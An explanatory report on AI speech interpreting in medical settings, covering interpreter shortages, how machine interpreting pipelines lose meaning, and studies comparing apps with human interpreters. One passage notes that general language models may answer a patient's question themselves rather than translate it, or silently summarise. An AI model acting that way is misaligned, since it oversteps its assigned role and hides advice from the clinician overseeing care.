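# AI Interpreting in Medical Care When Human Interpreters Are Scarce

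## Medical interpreting and the shortage of interpreters

Medical interpreting is the live translation of speech between a clinician and a patient who do not share a language. Trained interpreters do this in person or by telephone or video, and untrained relatives and bilingual staff also do much of it. Software can now do it within seconds. Whether a clinic should use the software depends on how accurate it is, what a human interpreter would have contributed, and why no human interpreter is present.

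### What an interpreter does

Suppose a father brings a two-year-old with a fever to an emergency department. The doctor asks in English whether the boy is congested. The father's language has one word for a blocked nose and another for a full chest, so the interpreter tells the doctor, "The interpreter needs to check whether you mean the nose or the chest." The doctor means the nose. The father answers and adds that he has been giving a spoon of the medicine whenever the boy feels hot. The interpreter puts this in the first person, as "I give him a spoon whenever he feels hot." The doctor writes down a teaspoon, but the interpreter points out that the father's word usually means a soup spoon. The doctor hands the father a syringe and asks him to show the amount. Later an aunt stops the interpreter in the corridor to ask what is wrong with the boy, and the interpreter sends her to the father.

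Speaking in the first person keeps the father and the doctor talking to each other and makes clear whose words are whose. To keep that clear, interpreters call themselves "the interpreter" when they speak for themselves. The two interruptions matter more for safety. Without the second, the doctor would have recorded perhaps a third of the real dose, even though the interpretation of every word would have been defensible.

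The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), a US non-profit that publishes a code of ethics and standards of practice for medical interpreters, describes interpreters as conduits, guardians of health literacy and cultural brokers in its *Public Comment on the Critical Importance of Language Access in Healthcare*. Software competes most directly for the conduit role. For *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* (2025), Brandenberger, Stedman and colleagues had interpreters and clinicians act out a consultation through Google Translate in early 2023. In Arabic, Urdu and Mandarin, the app translated "congestion" as a traffic jam, where a human interpreter would have stopped to ask what was meant.

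But not every working interpreter meets the standard in the example. The Certification Commission for Healthcare Interpreters (CCHI), one of two national certifiers in the United States, surveyed 1,444 people who interpret for US patients. According to CCHI's *Global Workforce Survey of Healthcare Interpreters* (2025), 26% of the organisations they worked for required no language test, and only 43% of respondents had employers who required training in healthcare interpreting.

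### Terms

Interpreting is for live speech, and translation is for written text, such as the instructions a patient takes home. Haynes (2026) explains in *AI and Language Access in Health Care* that someone can correct a translation before the patient reads it, but live speech leaves no time for review.

A professional interpreter has trained and passed tests, and works in person or remotely by telephone or video. A qualified interpreter is a US legal category based on tested proficiency, accuracy and adherence to interpreter ethics. An ad hoc interpreter is an untrained person who steps in, such as a relative or a bilingual nurse. Some hospitals keep lists of staff who speak other languages, and *Multilingualism in mental health care* warns that these staff may have to interpret without training, quality checks or pay for it.

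Machine interpreting is the use of software to translate speech into spoken or written words in another language during a conversation. Its quality depends heavily on how much recorded and written material exists to train the software. Languages with a lot of this material, such as Spanish, are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource, such as Khmu, a language of northern Laos that is also spoken in one California county's hospitals.

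### How many people need an interpreter

The usual US measure is limited English proficiency (LEP). *Number and Share of Limited English Proficient (LEP) Persons, by State, 1990-2024*, from the Migration Policy Institute, defines people with LEP as those aged five and over who speak another language at home and rate their own English below "very well". USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*, which uses the Census Bureau's survey, reports that 74.2 million people spoke another language at home in 2025 and that 63.1% of them spoke English "very well". That leaves about 27.4 million with LEP. The Migration Policy Institute put the 2023 figure at 27.7 million, more than half of them US citizens. Many papers repeat a figure of 25 million, which is becoming outdated. NCIHC still gave it as a minimum in 2025, citing an article about 2013. Haynes counts 6.4 million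 people with LEP in California alone.

In the United Kingdom, 1 million people cannot speak English well or at all, according to NHS England's *improvement framework community language translation and interpreting services*, as quoted by CIOL, the chartered body for linguists. The American total also includes people who speak English "well", so the two figures are not directly comparable. In Ireland, at least 95,000 people reported limited English in the 2022 census. Hurley O'Dwyer, Cordos and Phelan (2025), in *Language Matters*, think the true number is much higher, because more than 100,000 Ukrainians have sought protection there since March 2022.

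All of these totals are based on people's ratings of their own language ability. Some people who rate their English as good would struggle to follow a doctor's explanation of a biopsy, and some who are counted in the American total could manage a blood-pressure check without help. The totals show the size of the population, but they are a poor guide to how many consultations need an interpreter.

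A "shortage" of interpreters can mean that there is no qualified interpreter for the language, that the interpreter arrives too late, that nobody will pay for one, or that staff do not call a paid service that is available.

### No qualified person for the language

Most certified interpreters on the US registers, meaning those who have passed a national board's exams, are certified in Spanish. CCHI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) counted 5,204 certified interpreters at the end of 2023: 3,638 in Spanish, 225 in Mandarin and 203 in Arabic. The remaining 1,138 held certificates open to other languages, whose exams are entirely in English and so do not test interpreting between two languages. CCHI's website now lists over 5,300 certified interpreters.

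The other certifier, the National Board of Certification for Medical Interpreters (NBCMI), runs oral exams in six languages. NBCMI's *Annual Report 2024* lists these active certificates at the end of that year:

| Language | Active certificates |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 2,292 |
| Russian | 112 |
| Mandarin | 100 |
| Korean | 92 |
| Cantonese | 90 |
| Vietnamese | 33 |

More than a million people in the United States speak Vietnamese at home, and USAFacts reports that 44.4% of them speak English "very well", the lowest share of any language with that many speakers. That leaves more than 550,000 people with limited English proficiency (LEP), while 33 people hold NBCMI's Vietnamese certificate. In 2024, 23 candidates took the Vietnamese oral exam and two passed.

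These counts understate the supply of interpreters because certification is mostly voluntary. CCHI found that 35% of employers require it and that about four in ten freelancers lack it. Many uncertified interpreters are surely good, but a hospital that hires one has to check the interpreter's skills itself.

Smaller languages may have hardly any interpreters to certify. Swedish clinic staff in *One-time interventions, it doesn't lead to much* describe languages with one or two interpreters at most. Contra Costa Health, a Californian county system, employs 11 full-time interpreters for more than a dozen languages. A staff member there told Haynes that the county's large remote vendor could not cover the languages of some emergency and maternity patients. Vendors advertise 200 or 300 languages, but Haynes notes that they typically count any language for which they have at least one interpreter,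 however long the wait.

Without an interpreter, patients can misunderstand a serious diagnosis. In *The talking bit of medicine, that's the most important bit*, a doctor in Australia's Northern Territory recalls trying for ten days to book an interpreter of Burarra, an Aboriginal language, for a woman with cancer. The hospital was pressing to discharge her, so the specialist gave her the diagnosis in English, using gestures to explain her swollen belly. She thought she was being told that she was pregnant. Her family told the doctors about the misunderstanding, and an interpreter was later found who told her that she had cancer.

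Hospitals short of interpreters sometimes book one who speaks the closest widely spoken language instead of the patient's own. *Health information priorities and recommendations* reports that Karen-speaking women from Myanmar said Western Australian services mostly sent them interpreters for Burmese, Myanmar's national language, which was not the language they had asked for.

Training more interpreters and sharing them by telephone eases the shortage, but slowly. *Bridging the Language Gap in Healthcare* describes a programme in the Atlanta area that trained speakers of languages such as Amharic, Burmese, Dari and Swahili and let eight clinics and non-profit groups request them through a WhatsApp group. In its first four months, the programme filled 59 of 114 requests, or 52%. Software is a weak substitute for languages with very few trained interpreters, because they often have little recorded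 speech to train a model on. It is more promising for Vietnamese, which has a large press and is widely used online, than for Burarra.

### An interpreter who comes too late

Most figures on delay come from clinicians' recollections rather than logs, and they vary with the kind of service. *Nurses' Experiences of Working With Healthcare Interpreters When Caring for Patients* quotes one nurse who put the wait for an in-person interpreter at 25 minutes after the call. Other nurses in that review could book interpreters only for an hour, and one group described saving all their questions until the interpreter arrived. In *A National Memory Clinic Survey*, memory clinics in England and Wales complained of interpreters who cancelled at short notice or did not come. In Contra Costa, interpreting services are most strained overnight.

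Remote interpreting shortens the wait for an interpreter but doesn't remove it. In *Language Concordance and Interpreter Use for Spanish-Preferring Patients*, US primary care providers estimated that setting up an interpreter takes 3 to 5 minutes of a visit scheduled for 15 to 20, even though Spanish is the language with the most interpreters. They attributed most of the extra time to the interpreter having to listen to each remark and then repeat it. An app that waits for the speaker to finish has to do the same. It can save the time spent finding a tablet and waiting for a connection, but the conversation still takes longer than one in a shared language.

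Regional patients can wait all morning for an interpreter. A Karen woman outside Perth said she arrived early at a service, but staff could not find an interpreter and told her to wait.

Instant software is best suited to shortages in which an interpreter is available only after a delay, at least as a temporary measure. Brandenberger and colleagues suggest using an app for a child's first assessment at night, so that treatment can start, and bringing in a live interpreter before the child goes home.

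### No one to pay

A telephone interpreter costs a US provider roughly $2 to $5 a minute, and an in-person one about $45 to $150 or more an hour with a minimum booking, according to Haynes's interviews with buyers and vendors. At those rates, telephone interpreting for a 20-minute consultation costs about $40 to $100. The interpreter may receive only a small share of this. In CCHI's survey, most certified interpreters paid by the minute earned between 31 cents and a dollar a minute.

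These sums are a budget item for a large hospital, but they can exceed what a small practice earns from the patient. A US clinician in *Barriers to the use of trained interpreters in consultations with refugees* said that an interpreter cost more than the payment for the visit. An Irish respondent said that the practice often spent more on an interpreter than it received for that patient in a whole year, so it went without one at some appointments. A third respondent said that the health authority in Calgary had ended its in-person service and that the remaining provider charged patients.

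*Multilingualism in mental health care* cites the Migrant Integration Policy Index, in which only 10 of 56 countries provide free, qualified interpreting to patients who need it.

Where no one pays for interpreting, interpreters may well exist, so the remedy is public funding or insurance that reimburses the clinic. Funding is only a partial remedy without standards for interpreters. According to Hurley O'Dwyer and colleagues, Ireland has no regulation that sets standards for healthcare interpreters, and an agency can send someone with no training or assessment. Cheap software is most tempting in settings without funding, because the clinic's alternative is no interpreter, but using it also reduces the pressure on whoever should have been paying for interpreters.

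### A service that staff do not call

Underuse is the strangest of the four, since an interpreter is available, answers promptly and costs the clinician nothing. Brandenberger and colleagues report that a paediatric emergency department used professional interpreters for only 15% of patients who did not speak the local languages, although telephone interpreting ran around the clock. The figure comes from *The use of intercultural interpreter services at a pediatric emergency department* (Buser, Gessler and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study on which Brandenberger also worked. Its findings are worse than the citation suggests, and it gives more information about the problem.

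The department belongs to Bern University Hospital in Switzerland and paid for the telephone service itself. In 2021 the researchers selected families whose nationality suggested a first language other than German, French or English. They telephoned the parents within a week of the visit and graded their language proficiency on the European scale, which runs from A1 (very limited) to C2 (excellent). They classed parents at A1 or A2, and any who asked for an interpreter, as having limited proficiency. These parents accounted for 262 of 1,414 visits. The researchers used the interpreting service's bills to identify who had received an interpreter.

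From April to June, the figure was 14 of 127 visits, or 11.0%. Over the summer, the department tried to raise it by offering staff an online course and a two-hour training session, putting reminders in the weekly news, and giving triage nurses a short set of questions for spotting families who needed help. After this campaign, from October to early December, the figure was 20 of 135, or 14.8%, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

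Some parents at A2 surely got through a visit for a cough unaided, but of the 163 parents the team interviewed who had gone without an interpreter, 88 said they had wanted one. Interpreters were present at 34 visits, so even among families who wanted one, no more than about 28% (34 of 122) got one.

This was partly because someone had to ask for an interpreter. Only about a quarter of the interviewed families (46 of 178) knew that the free service existed. Many parents also overrated their German. Of the 105 whom the researchers graded A2, 81 rated themselves B1 or above, so parents with limited German will often say yes when a nurse asks whether they speak it. The department was also unusually busy that autumn, and staff worried that interpreting would take time. About a third of the families without a professional interpreter used an ad hoc one, and in nearly half of the cases where the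 parents gave that person's age (22 of 46), the person was under 18.

The Bern figures are small and come from one department, but the pattern recurs elsewhere. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* (Odedra, Averill and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies. In one from Australia, the records of 78 emergency visits by patients with LEP mentioned an interpreter only once, though staff may have used interpreters without recording it. Missing records are a less likely explanation for low use in another study, of a project to promote telephone interpreting. The share of records that noted whether staff had used an interpreter rose from 10% to 76%, but use of telephone interpreting reached only 18.6%.

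Making interpreters easier to use seems to help more than urging staff to use them. In *Long Overdue*, nurses and doctors whose hospital had introduced two-handset interpreter telephones reported using them for brief exchanges in which they might previously have got by without an interpreter. They also thought that delays in connecting discouraged people from using the telephones again. An app on the clinician's own phone is even more convenient, and clinicians might well use it when they would not use the telephone service, though it would not have helped the Bern parents who said their German was fine.

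## How a machine interprets a conversation and where meaning is lost

Interpreting software traditionally uses three programs in sequence. The first turns speech into text, the second translates the text, and the third reads the translation aloud. The newest systems do all of this with a single model. The three-program approach is slower but easier to follow, because the first two programs each produce text.

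### One sentence through the relay

Suppose a doctor asks a patient from Mexico about Monday's blood-pressure tablets. The patient answers, "No me tomé las dos pastillas. Se me fue el avión." In English this is "I didn't take the two tablets. It slipped my mind." The second sentence is an idiom that literally means the plane left without the speaker.

The microphone turns the sound in the room into a digital recording. A phone on the desk may be nearer to the doctor, or to a noisy pump, than to the patient. If a cough covers a word, no later step can recover that word from the recording.

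The software then has to detect the speech in the recording and identify who is talking, in which language, and when they have finished. It passes on each turn as a short stretch of audio. It relies mainly on pauses to detect the end of a turn, which works poorly with patients who stop to think. If the software cuts in after "pastillas", the idiom becomes a separate turn, without the mention of tablets that would explain it. If it picks up the voice a fraction of a second late, it clips the first word, which here is "no". Spanish puts "no" before the verb, so the first word of a short answer is often the most important.

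Speech recognition converts this audio into Spanish text by choosing the most likely words for the sounds. In Mexican pronunciation, "dos pastillas" (two tablets) and "doce pastillas" (twelve tablets) differ by one short vowel. Both phrases are grammatical, so the software can't use grammar to tell which one the patient said.

Some systems edit the transcript before translating it. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes how LingualAI, an app built at UTHealth Houston, refines the transcript using the earlier dialogue and a medical vocabulary, to which clinicians can add unusual terms. If the doctor has just mentioned two tablets, such editing can change "doce" (twelve) back to "dos" (two). It can also introduce errors, for instance by deleting a "no" that looks like a stammer or replacing a rare drug name with a common one.

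The idiom is most at risk when the system translates the Spanish text into English. "I missed my plane" is a fair translation of the words and a believable excuse. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in health interpreting, reports that current systems often miss idioms, emotional tone and context. It also reports that most of the evidence concerns written text and that studies of live speech are sparse.

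Speech synthesis turns the English text into a voice. The text doesn't record the patient's hesitation, so the voice can't convey it. When Singh and colleagues tested LingualAI, most of the remaining errors were in delivery rather than meaning, such as misplaced pauses in a question about a nasal rinse or a mechanical rhythm in a sentence meant to reassure. But the test used native speakers acting from scripts, so it didn't include the conditions in which the microphone and speech recognition usually fail. On a busy ward, more of the errors would probably come from those two earlier steps.

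### How a mistake becomes a fluent sentence

Here is how the patient's answer could go wrong:

| Step | What it passes on |
|---|---|
| The patient speaks | No me tomé las dos pastillas. Se me fue el avión. |
| Turn detection | The same audio without the "no" |
| Speech recognition | me tomé las doce pastillas se me fue el avión |
| Clean-up | Me tomé las 12 pastillas. Se me fue el avión. |
| Translation | I took the 12 tablets. I missed my plane. |
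| Speech synthesis | The English sentences in a clear, even voice |

Each program receives only what the previous one passed on. The translation program never receives the audio, and its English is faithful to the Spanish text it was given. The recogniser may have rated "doce" as a doubtful guess, but a simple relay does not pass that rating on with the text. Clean-up then adds punctuation and digits, which make the guess look like a careful record.

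Small error rates also add up across steps. If each of four steps handled 95% of sentences correctly, and the errors were independent, about 81% of sentences would be correct at the end. In a real relay, the share can be higher when context allows a mistake to be corrected, or lower when one mistake causes others. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, argues for testing these systems from end to end, because good results at one stage don't guarantee a faithful final result.

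A doctor who hears "I took the 12 tablets" will be alarmed and ask again. "I took the two tablets" is a more dangerous output because it is the answer the doctor expected, and the machine only has to drop the "no" to produce it. If the patient's blood pressure is still high, the doctor may raise the dose of a medicine that the patient forgot to take.

### Words that nobody said

Speech recognition can also add words. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues reported that Whisper, a widely used OpenAI recogniser, sometimes transcribed whole phrases that nobody had spoken. Such recognisers generate likely text, and can keep doing so when the audio contains little or no speech. This is a particular worry in medicine, where patients fall silent because they are in pain, searching for a word or crying. When the recogniser passes its text to a translation system, an invented Spanish sentence becomes an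 English one that sounds as natural as the rest.

Whisper is now an old system, and its successors make fewer errors overall. OpenAI released GPT-Transcribe in July 2026. *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives company figures that put GPT-Transcribe's error rate at 8.98% on real-world recordings in nine languages, against 15.21% for Whisper. On a second test, covering 22 languages, the rates were 19.27% and 40.37%. These overall rates don't show whether invented text has become rarer at the same pace.

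Speech recognisers can still invent output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), which documents Google's own transcription models, lists these "hallucinations" among their possible limitations. A clinic should assume that any recogniser may occasionally do this, and silence is a good test condition.

### Straight from speech to speech

A direct system takes in speech in one language and generates speech in another. DeepL, a German translation company, launched one called Aure v2 in November 2026. *DeepL Unveils Aure v2, Its Fastest Voice AI Translator Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as combining the three steps of the relay into one model, which removes the handoffs where delay builds up and meaning can be lost.

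OpenAI's equivalent is gpt-realtime-translate. OpenAI's *Build Live Translation Apps with gpt-realtime-translate* (2026) says the model was trained on thousands of hours of professional interpreters' audio, partly so that it would wait for enough context before speaking. It translates while the speaker is still talking, and its voice follows the speaker's tone and pitch. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* likewise describes its model as preserving intonation and pacing. If this works well in a clinic, a doctor could hear that a patient sounded frightened or unsure, which the relay loses when it converts speech to text.

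However, a direct system is harder to check than a relay. When a relay makes a mistake, a bilingual reviewer can compare the recording with the Spanish text, and the Spanish text with the English, to find the step that lost the "no". A direct system has no text between the Spanish speech and the spoken English. Developers who use gpt-realtime-translate can display a transcript of the original speech, but a separate model produces it, so the transcript may contain the "no" while the spoken English lacks it, or the other way round. A mismatch is a useful warning, but the transcript does not show how the translating model processed the sound.

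Correcting a direct system is also difficult. A clinic can give LingualAI a list of drug names, but OpenAI accepts no glossaries, pronunciation guides or custom instructions for gpt-realtime-translate. OpenAI warns that the model sometimes substitutes wrong names and advises developers to test medical terms directly.

### One general model with the whole conversation

Another design is to give the whole conversation to a large language model, the kind of AI behind general chatbots, and tell it to interpret. In a consultation about a feverish toddler, this context makes the model less likely to translate "congestion" as a traffic jam, as Google Translate did in early 2023. It could also infer that "missed" means "forgot to take" when a patient is talking about tablets, rather than "arrived too late for", as with a plane.

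It is less certain how much context helps. IT之家 reports that in OpenAI's test of GPT-Transcribe, adding background information raised the share of speech recognised with the right meaning from 41.6% to 45.2%. This is a modest gain on what must be a hard test, and it applies only to speech recognition.

General models can also fail in a way that a relay does not. OpenAI warns that they may answer a question or follow an instruction instead of translating it. If a patient asks, "Should I take all of them now?" and the model replies, "No, just take the next dose," it has given medical advice, and the doctor may never learn that the patient asked. Briva-Iglesias describes a related problem, in which a tool that people think of as a translator starts to summarise or simplify without their noticing.

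Context can help the model recognize an unclear word, but it can also mislead, because the model may fill in the word that seems most likely given the conversation so far. If "two" appears in the transcript, the doctor can't tell from the transcript whether it came from the patient's voice or from the doctor's own earlier question.

### The systems in use in late 2026

Google announced its latest model on 2 December 2026, in Li and Crew's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, and began adding it to the Google Translate app. It covers more than 70 languages, according to GadgetBond's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). In Google's tests, as reported in GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026), the first translated sound came 1.83 seconds after the speaker started, down from 3.20 seconds with the previous model. But the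 average gap between the end of a word and the start of its translation grew from 4.00 to 4.81 seconds.

The second measure matters more for safety. In German, a patient who is not taking two tablets might say, "Ich nehme die zwei Tabletten nicht", with "nicht" ("not") at the end. Software that starts translating early may say "I take the two tablets" before the patient says "nicht". The software must either wait for the end of the sentence or correct itself afterwards, and a doctor who has started asking the next question may miss the correction.

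Translation quality in the same test rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on an automated scale with a maximum of 1. These scores are not percentages of words translated correctly. The test used 1,500 stretches of speech in 12 language pairs, so most of the 70 languages have no score.

DeepL reported that Aure v2 halved its predecessor's median delay, but EconoTimes' *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%* (2026) notes that the company gave neither the delay in seconds nor the test method.

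| System | Languages | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live Translate | More than 70 | First sound after 1.83 s; average word lag 4.81 s | GeekRadar, GadgetBond |
| gpt-realtime-translate | More than 70 in, 13 out | "Low latency", no figure | OpenAI |
| Aure v2 | 6 | Half that of the previous model | Faisal, EconoTimes |
| LingualAI | Tested in English and Spanish | 9.7 s per message on average | Singh and colleagues |

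People who share a language usually answer each other in under a second, so it is hard to accept Singh and colleagues' claim that a 9.7-second delay falls within a typical conversational pause. Each of their test scripts had 11 lines, so the delays in one such exchange would total nearly two minutes.

Before relying on a model's language count, a clinic needs to check which languages it covers and in which directions. OpenAI's model can translate from Arabic, Burmese, Haitian Creole and Swahili but not into them. A doctor could use it to understand a patient who speaks one of these languages but not to reply. Vietnamese works in both directions, which is encouraging because the United States has so few certified Vietnamese interpreters. The input list includes Latin and Esperanto but not Amharic, Somali or Urdu. It also has a single entry for "Chinese", whereas US certifiers test Mandarin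 and Cantonese interpreters separately.

All the delay figures in the table come from the organisations that built the systems. Singh and colleagues cite a separate study that compared three commercial apps with professional interpreters and found none of the apps suitable for safe two-way clinical conversation.

### Noise, accents and several people talking

Developers' own warnings are a good guide to what will go wrong in a clinic. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, the predecessor of Google's current model, can struggle to detect the language when speakers have non-native accents, use similar languages or switch rapidly between languages, and may not filter out all background noise. According to GeekRadar, Google says that with the newer model, the app is less likely to pick up its own voice from the loudspeaker and translate it.

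The warning about accents also applies to patients who speak Spanish as a second language, including many people from Mexico and Guatemala who grew up with an Indigenous language. If a clinic books them a Spanish session, they have to use their second language, and the software may handle their Spanish worse than a native speaker's. Native speakers can also be at a disadvantage. Briva-Iglesias cites research that found racial disparities in speech recognition, first outside healthcare and later in conversations between patients and nurses.

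Dialect causes problems even when the software recognises every word. "Se me fue el avión" is a Mexican expression, and a patient from Spain would probably put it differently. A single "Arabic" menu option covers patients from Morocco and Iraq, who can have difficulty understanding each other. Singh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other dialects or language pairs.

Many bilingual patients mix languages in one sentence. OpenAI's model is designed not to translate speech that is already in the listener's language, so if a patient says "Me duele el chest when I breathe", it may translate the Spanish and produce no audio for the English. A doctor in the same room still hears the English words, but one on a telephone line that mutes the original voice may miss them. OpenAI therefore advises developers to lower the original audio while the translation plays rather than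 mute it.

Consultations with families are harder still because people talk over each other. A father may say "two spoons" and a grandmother may correct him with "no, one" while the child cries. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime translation* recommends a separate audio track for each speaker, because mixed audio makes it harder to tell who is speaking and to handle overlapping speech. Separate tracks are easy in a video call where everyone has a microphone, but nearly impossible with one phone on a desk. According to Google DeepMind, Google's earlier model could also get stuck on one voice when several people spoke in quick succession. The doctor would then hear the father's and grandmother's answers as if one person had changed their mind.

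Distress causes several of these problems at once. People who are frightened or short of breath speak in fragments, stop mid-sentence and talk over others. Kokorelias and colleagues warn that when software loses the emotional tone, clinicians may misjudge how urgent or serious a concern is. Direct systems that imitate the speaker's voice may reduce this risk, but they can still get the words wrong.

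### What the software leaves undone

The human interpreter in the earlier example twice stopped the conversation to clear up an ambiguous word. Software built only to translate doesn't do this. OpenAI designed gpt-realtime-translate to add nothing of its own, which keeps it from answering the patient's questions itself, but also from asking for clarification when a sentence could mean two things.

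Such a model may also be unable to bring in a human interpreter when a conversation is going badly. *Gemini 3.5 Live translate*, Google's technical documentation for the model, lists "function calling", the ability to trigger other software, as unsupported, so the model cannot get an interpreter that way. The app's developer has to add a way to detect trouble and bring someone in.

Singh and colleagues describe a design for LingualAI that monitors the system's confidence and brings in a certified interpreter when it detects uncertainty, ambiguity or a high-stakes subject. But their study asked clinicians to rate recorded lines, so it did not test whether the system would call an interpreter at the right moment. Kokorelias and colleagues instead propose that staff in high-risk conversations stop and defer to an interpreter whenever it is uncertain that the patient has understood.

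Such a rule works only if someone notices the uncertainty. A patient who says "yes" to every question may have understood none of them, even if the software translates each answer perfectly.

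## How accurate machines are beside professional interpreters

Clinicians started using translation apps with patients before anyone knew much about how accurate the apps were. *The patient-safety implications of AI-based communication with migrants in general practice* (Cronin, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reviews research published between July 2017 and October 2024 on AI in live conversations between clinicians and refugees or migrants. The team screened 220 articles and kept five. All five relied on interviews, none dealt specifically with general practice, and none measured how often the software made mistakes. Yet in an Irish study the team cites, 61% of participating GPs used Google Translate with patients who had limited English.

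Two studies from 2026 compare software directly with interpreters. Much of the apparent conflict between their results comes from differences in the languages, the kind of speech and the scoring. In one, LingualAI, the app built at UTHealth Houston, conveyed meaning about as well as certified interpreters. The other counted clinically significant errors, which could change a diagnosis, a treatment or what the patient does. Google Translate's voice mode made such errors in a third of the passages it interpreted, while interpreters made them in about one in twenty.

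### LingualAI and certified interpreters

Singh and colleagues wrote scripts for three ear, nose and throat visits, with 18 lines for the clinician in English and 15 for the patient in Spanish. Native speakers recorded the lines, and the app LingualAI and two certified interpreters each interpreted them. Nine bilingual clinicians listened to the interpretations without knowing which came from the app and scored them from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities.

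Before the test, the team set a non-inferiority margin of 0.30 points, the largest shortfall it would accept. The team then subtracted the app's average score from the interpreters' average. A difference measured on a small sample is uncertain, so the team also calculated an upper limit on how large the true difference could plausibly be. The app passed only if this limit was below 0.30.

| Quality | Interpreters' lead (points) | Upper limit | Did the app pass? |
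|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | No |
| Pacing | 0.40 | 0.55 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | No |
| Intonation and rhythm | 0.59 | 0.81 | No |
| Clinical confidence | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
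| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

The app failed on vocabulary and grammar even though the measured differences were below the 0.30 margin, because the data could not rule out a larger gap. A pass does not mean that the app was as good as the interpreters, who were measurably better on completeness but by less than the margin. Singh and colleagues' choice of margin was also a judgement, based partly on bilingual clinicians' view that a shift of 0.30 would begin to affect their confidence without changing the literal meaning. When the team tried a stricter margin of 0.20 on two of the three visits, only terminology passed.

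An average can also hide a rare but dangerous mistake. Suppose the app had reversed the meaning of one line in 33, scoring 1 where the interpreters scored 5, and had matched them on every other line. Its average would have been 0.12 lower than theirs, close to the 0.13 gap the study found for meaning. The raters' comments don't suggest errors this serious, since most of their complaints were about delivery. But the study did not count clinically significant errors, the figure a clinic most needs.

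The clinicians often disagreed about individual lines. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.31 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. A common rule of thumb is to require at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. The raters had no joint training, so one may have given a 4 where another would have given a 5. Alpha was also low partly because most scores were 5, which leaves little variation for raters to agree on. The disagreement hardly matters for a gap as wide as the one in fluency, but it matters more where the app passed narrowly. On completeness, the upper limit was only 0.05 below the margin, and a different panel might well have failed the app.

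The team that built LingualAI also ran this test, so an independent repeat would be valuable. However, raters could probably recognise the app's synthetic voice and may have given it lower scores for fluency and confidence as a result.

### Google Translate and what doctors really say

For *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (2026), Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues took 14 segments of doctors' speech from recordings of real outpatient visits. The segments averaged 78.5 words, and the doctors said "um", restarted sentences and changed direction. In one, a doctor moved from a cyst behind the knee to blood clots, infection, swelling and blood tests with hardly a pause.

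In early 2026 an investigator read each segment aloud to Google Translate's voice mode on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. One interpreter per language worked from the original recordings. Professional translators who had not heard the originals then translated both versions back into English, a check known as back-translation. Researchers marked the differences from the original, and a clinician with 25 years of experience judged which were clinically significant, without knowing whether a segment came from the app or an interpreter. The clinician did not count "swelling" in place of "cyst" as significant, but did count a change to an instruction that applied every morning "even if you don't have a headache," which came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning."

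| Language | Segments with a clinically significant error: app | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Amharic | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

The app's error rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese together, and 42.9% in the other four languages. These rates are for long segments, and the rate for a single sentence would be lower. If a segment contains about five sentences and errors occur independently in each, a 33.3% rate per segment corresponds to about 8% per sentence.

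The design favoured the app in one respect, because the app received speech read by a researcher at close range while the interpreters worked from clinic recordings. Translators' mistakes in back-translation could have been counted as errors by the app or the interpreters. After an initial check of how well they agreed, one researcher marked the app's segments and another marked the interpreters', so a difference in strictness could have affected the comparison. A single clinician decided which errors were serious.

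More qualified interpreters would also have made a stronger comparison. These interpreters had completed a four-week course in 2024 or 2025, and none held national certification. The Amharic interpreter made three of their four serious errors and did hardly better than the app. The other five interpreters made one serious error in 70 segments.

In Burmese, the app made eight clinically significant errors but only four linguistic ones, and in Swahili it made seven and five. These counts seem inconsistent, because the clinician reviewed only segments that the researchers had already marked as wrong. The paper does not explain the difference, but the linguistic counts may leave out segments marked as partly wrong.

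The paper's test statistics also differ between the abstract and the results section (19.78 and 7.12 for linguistic errors). The abstract's numbers also appear in the March preprint, *There's not an APP for That* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026), so they are probably left over from an earlier analysis. The error rates are the same in both versions, so they are safer to use.

### The chance of a serious error in one visit

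A rate per segment understates the risk to a patient, who hears many segments. Suppose a doctor speaks ten segments in a visit, which is about 785 words, or roughly five minutes of talking. If each segment has the same chance *p* of a clinically significant error, and errors occur independently, the chance that all ten are free of such errors is (1 − *p*)^10, so the chance of at least one such error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

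| Who interprets | Error rate per segment | Chance of at least one in ten segments |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, all six languages | 33.3% | 98% |
| Google Translate, Spanish and Vietnamese | 14.3% | 79% |
| Google Translate, the other four | 42.9% | Over 99% |
| Interpreters, all six languages | 4.8% | 39% |

However, errors are unlikely to be independent. If the software gets a drug name wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again, and a strong accent or a noisy room affects the whole visit. When errors cluster like this, more visits have none, and the visits that do have errors have several. In the extreme case, a third of visits would be wrong throughout and the rest would have no errors, so the share of visits with at least one error would fall from 98% to 33%.

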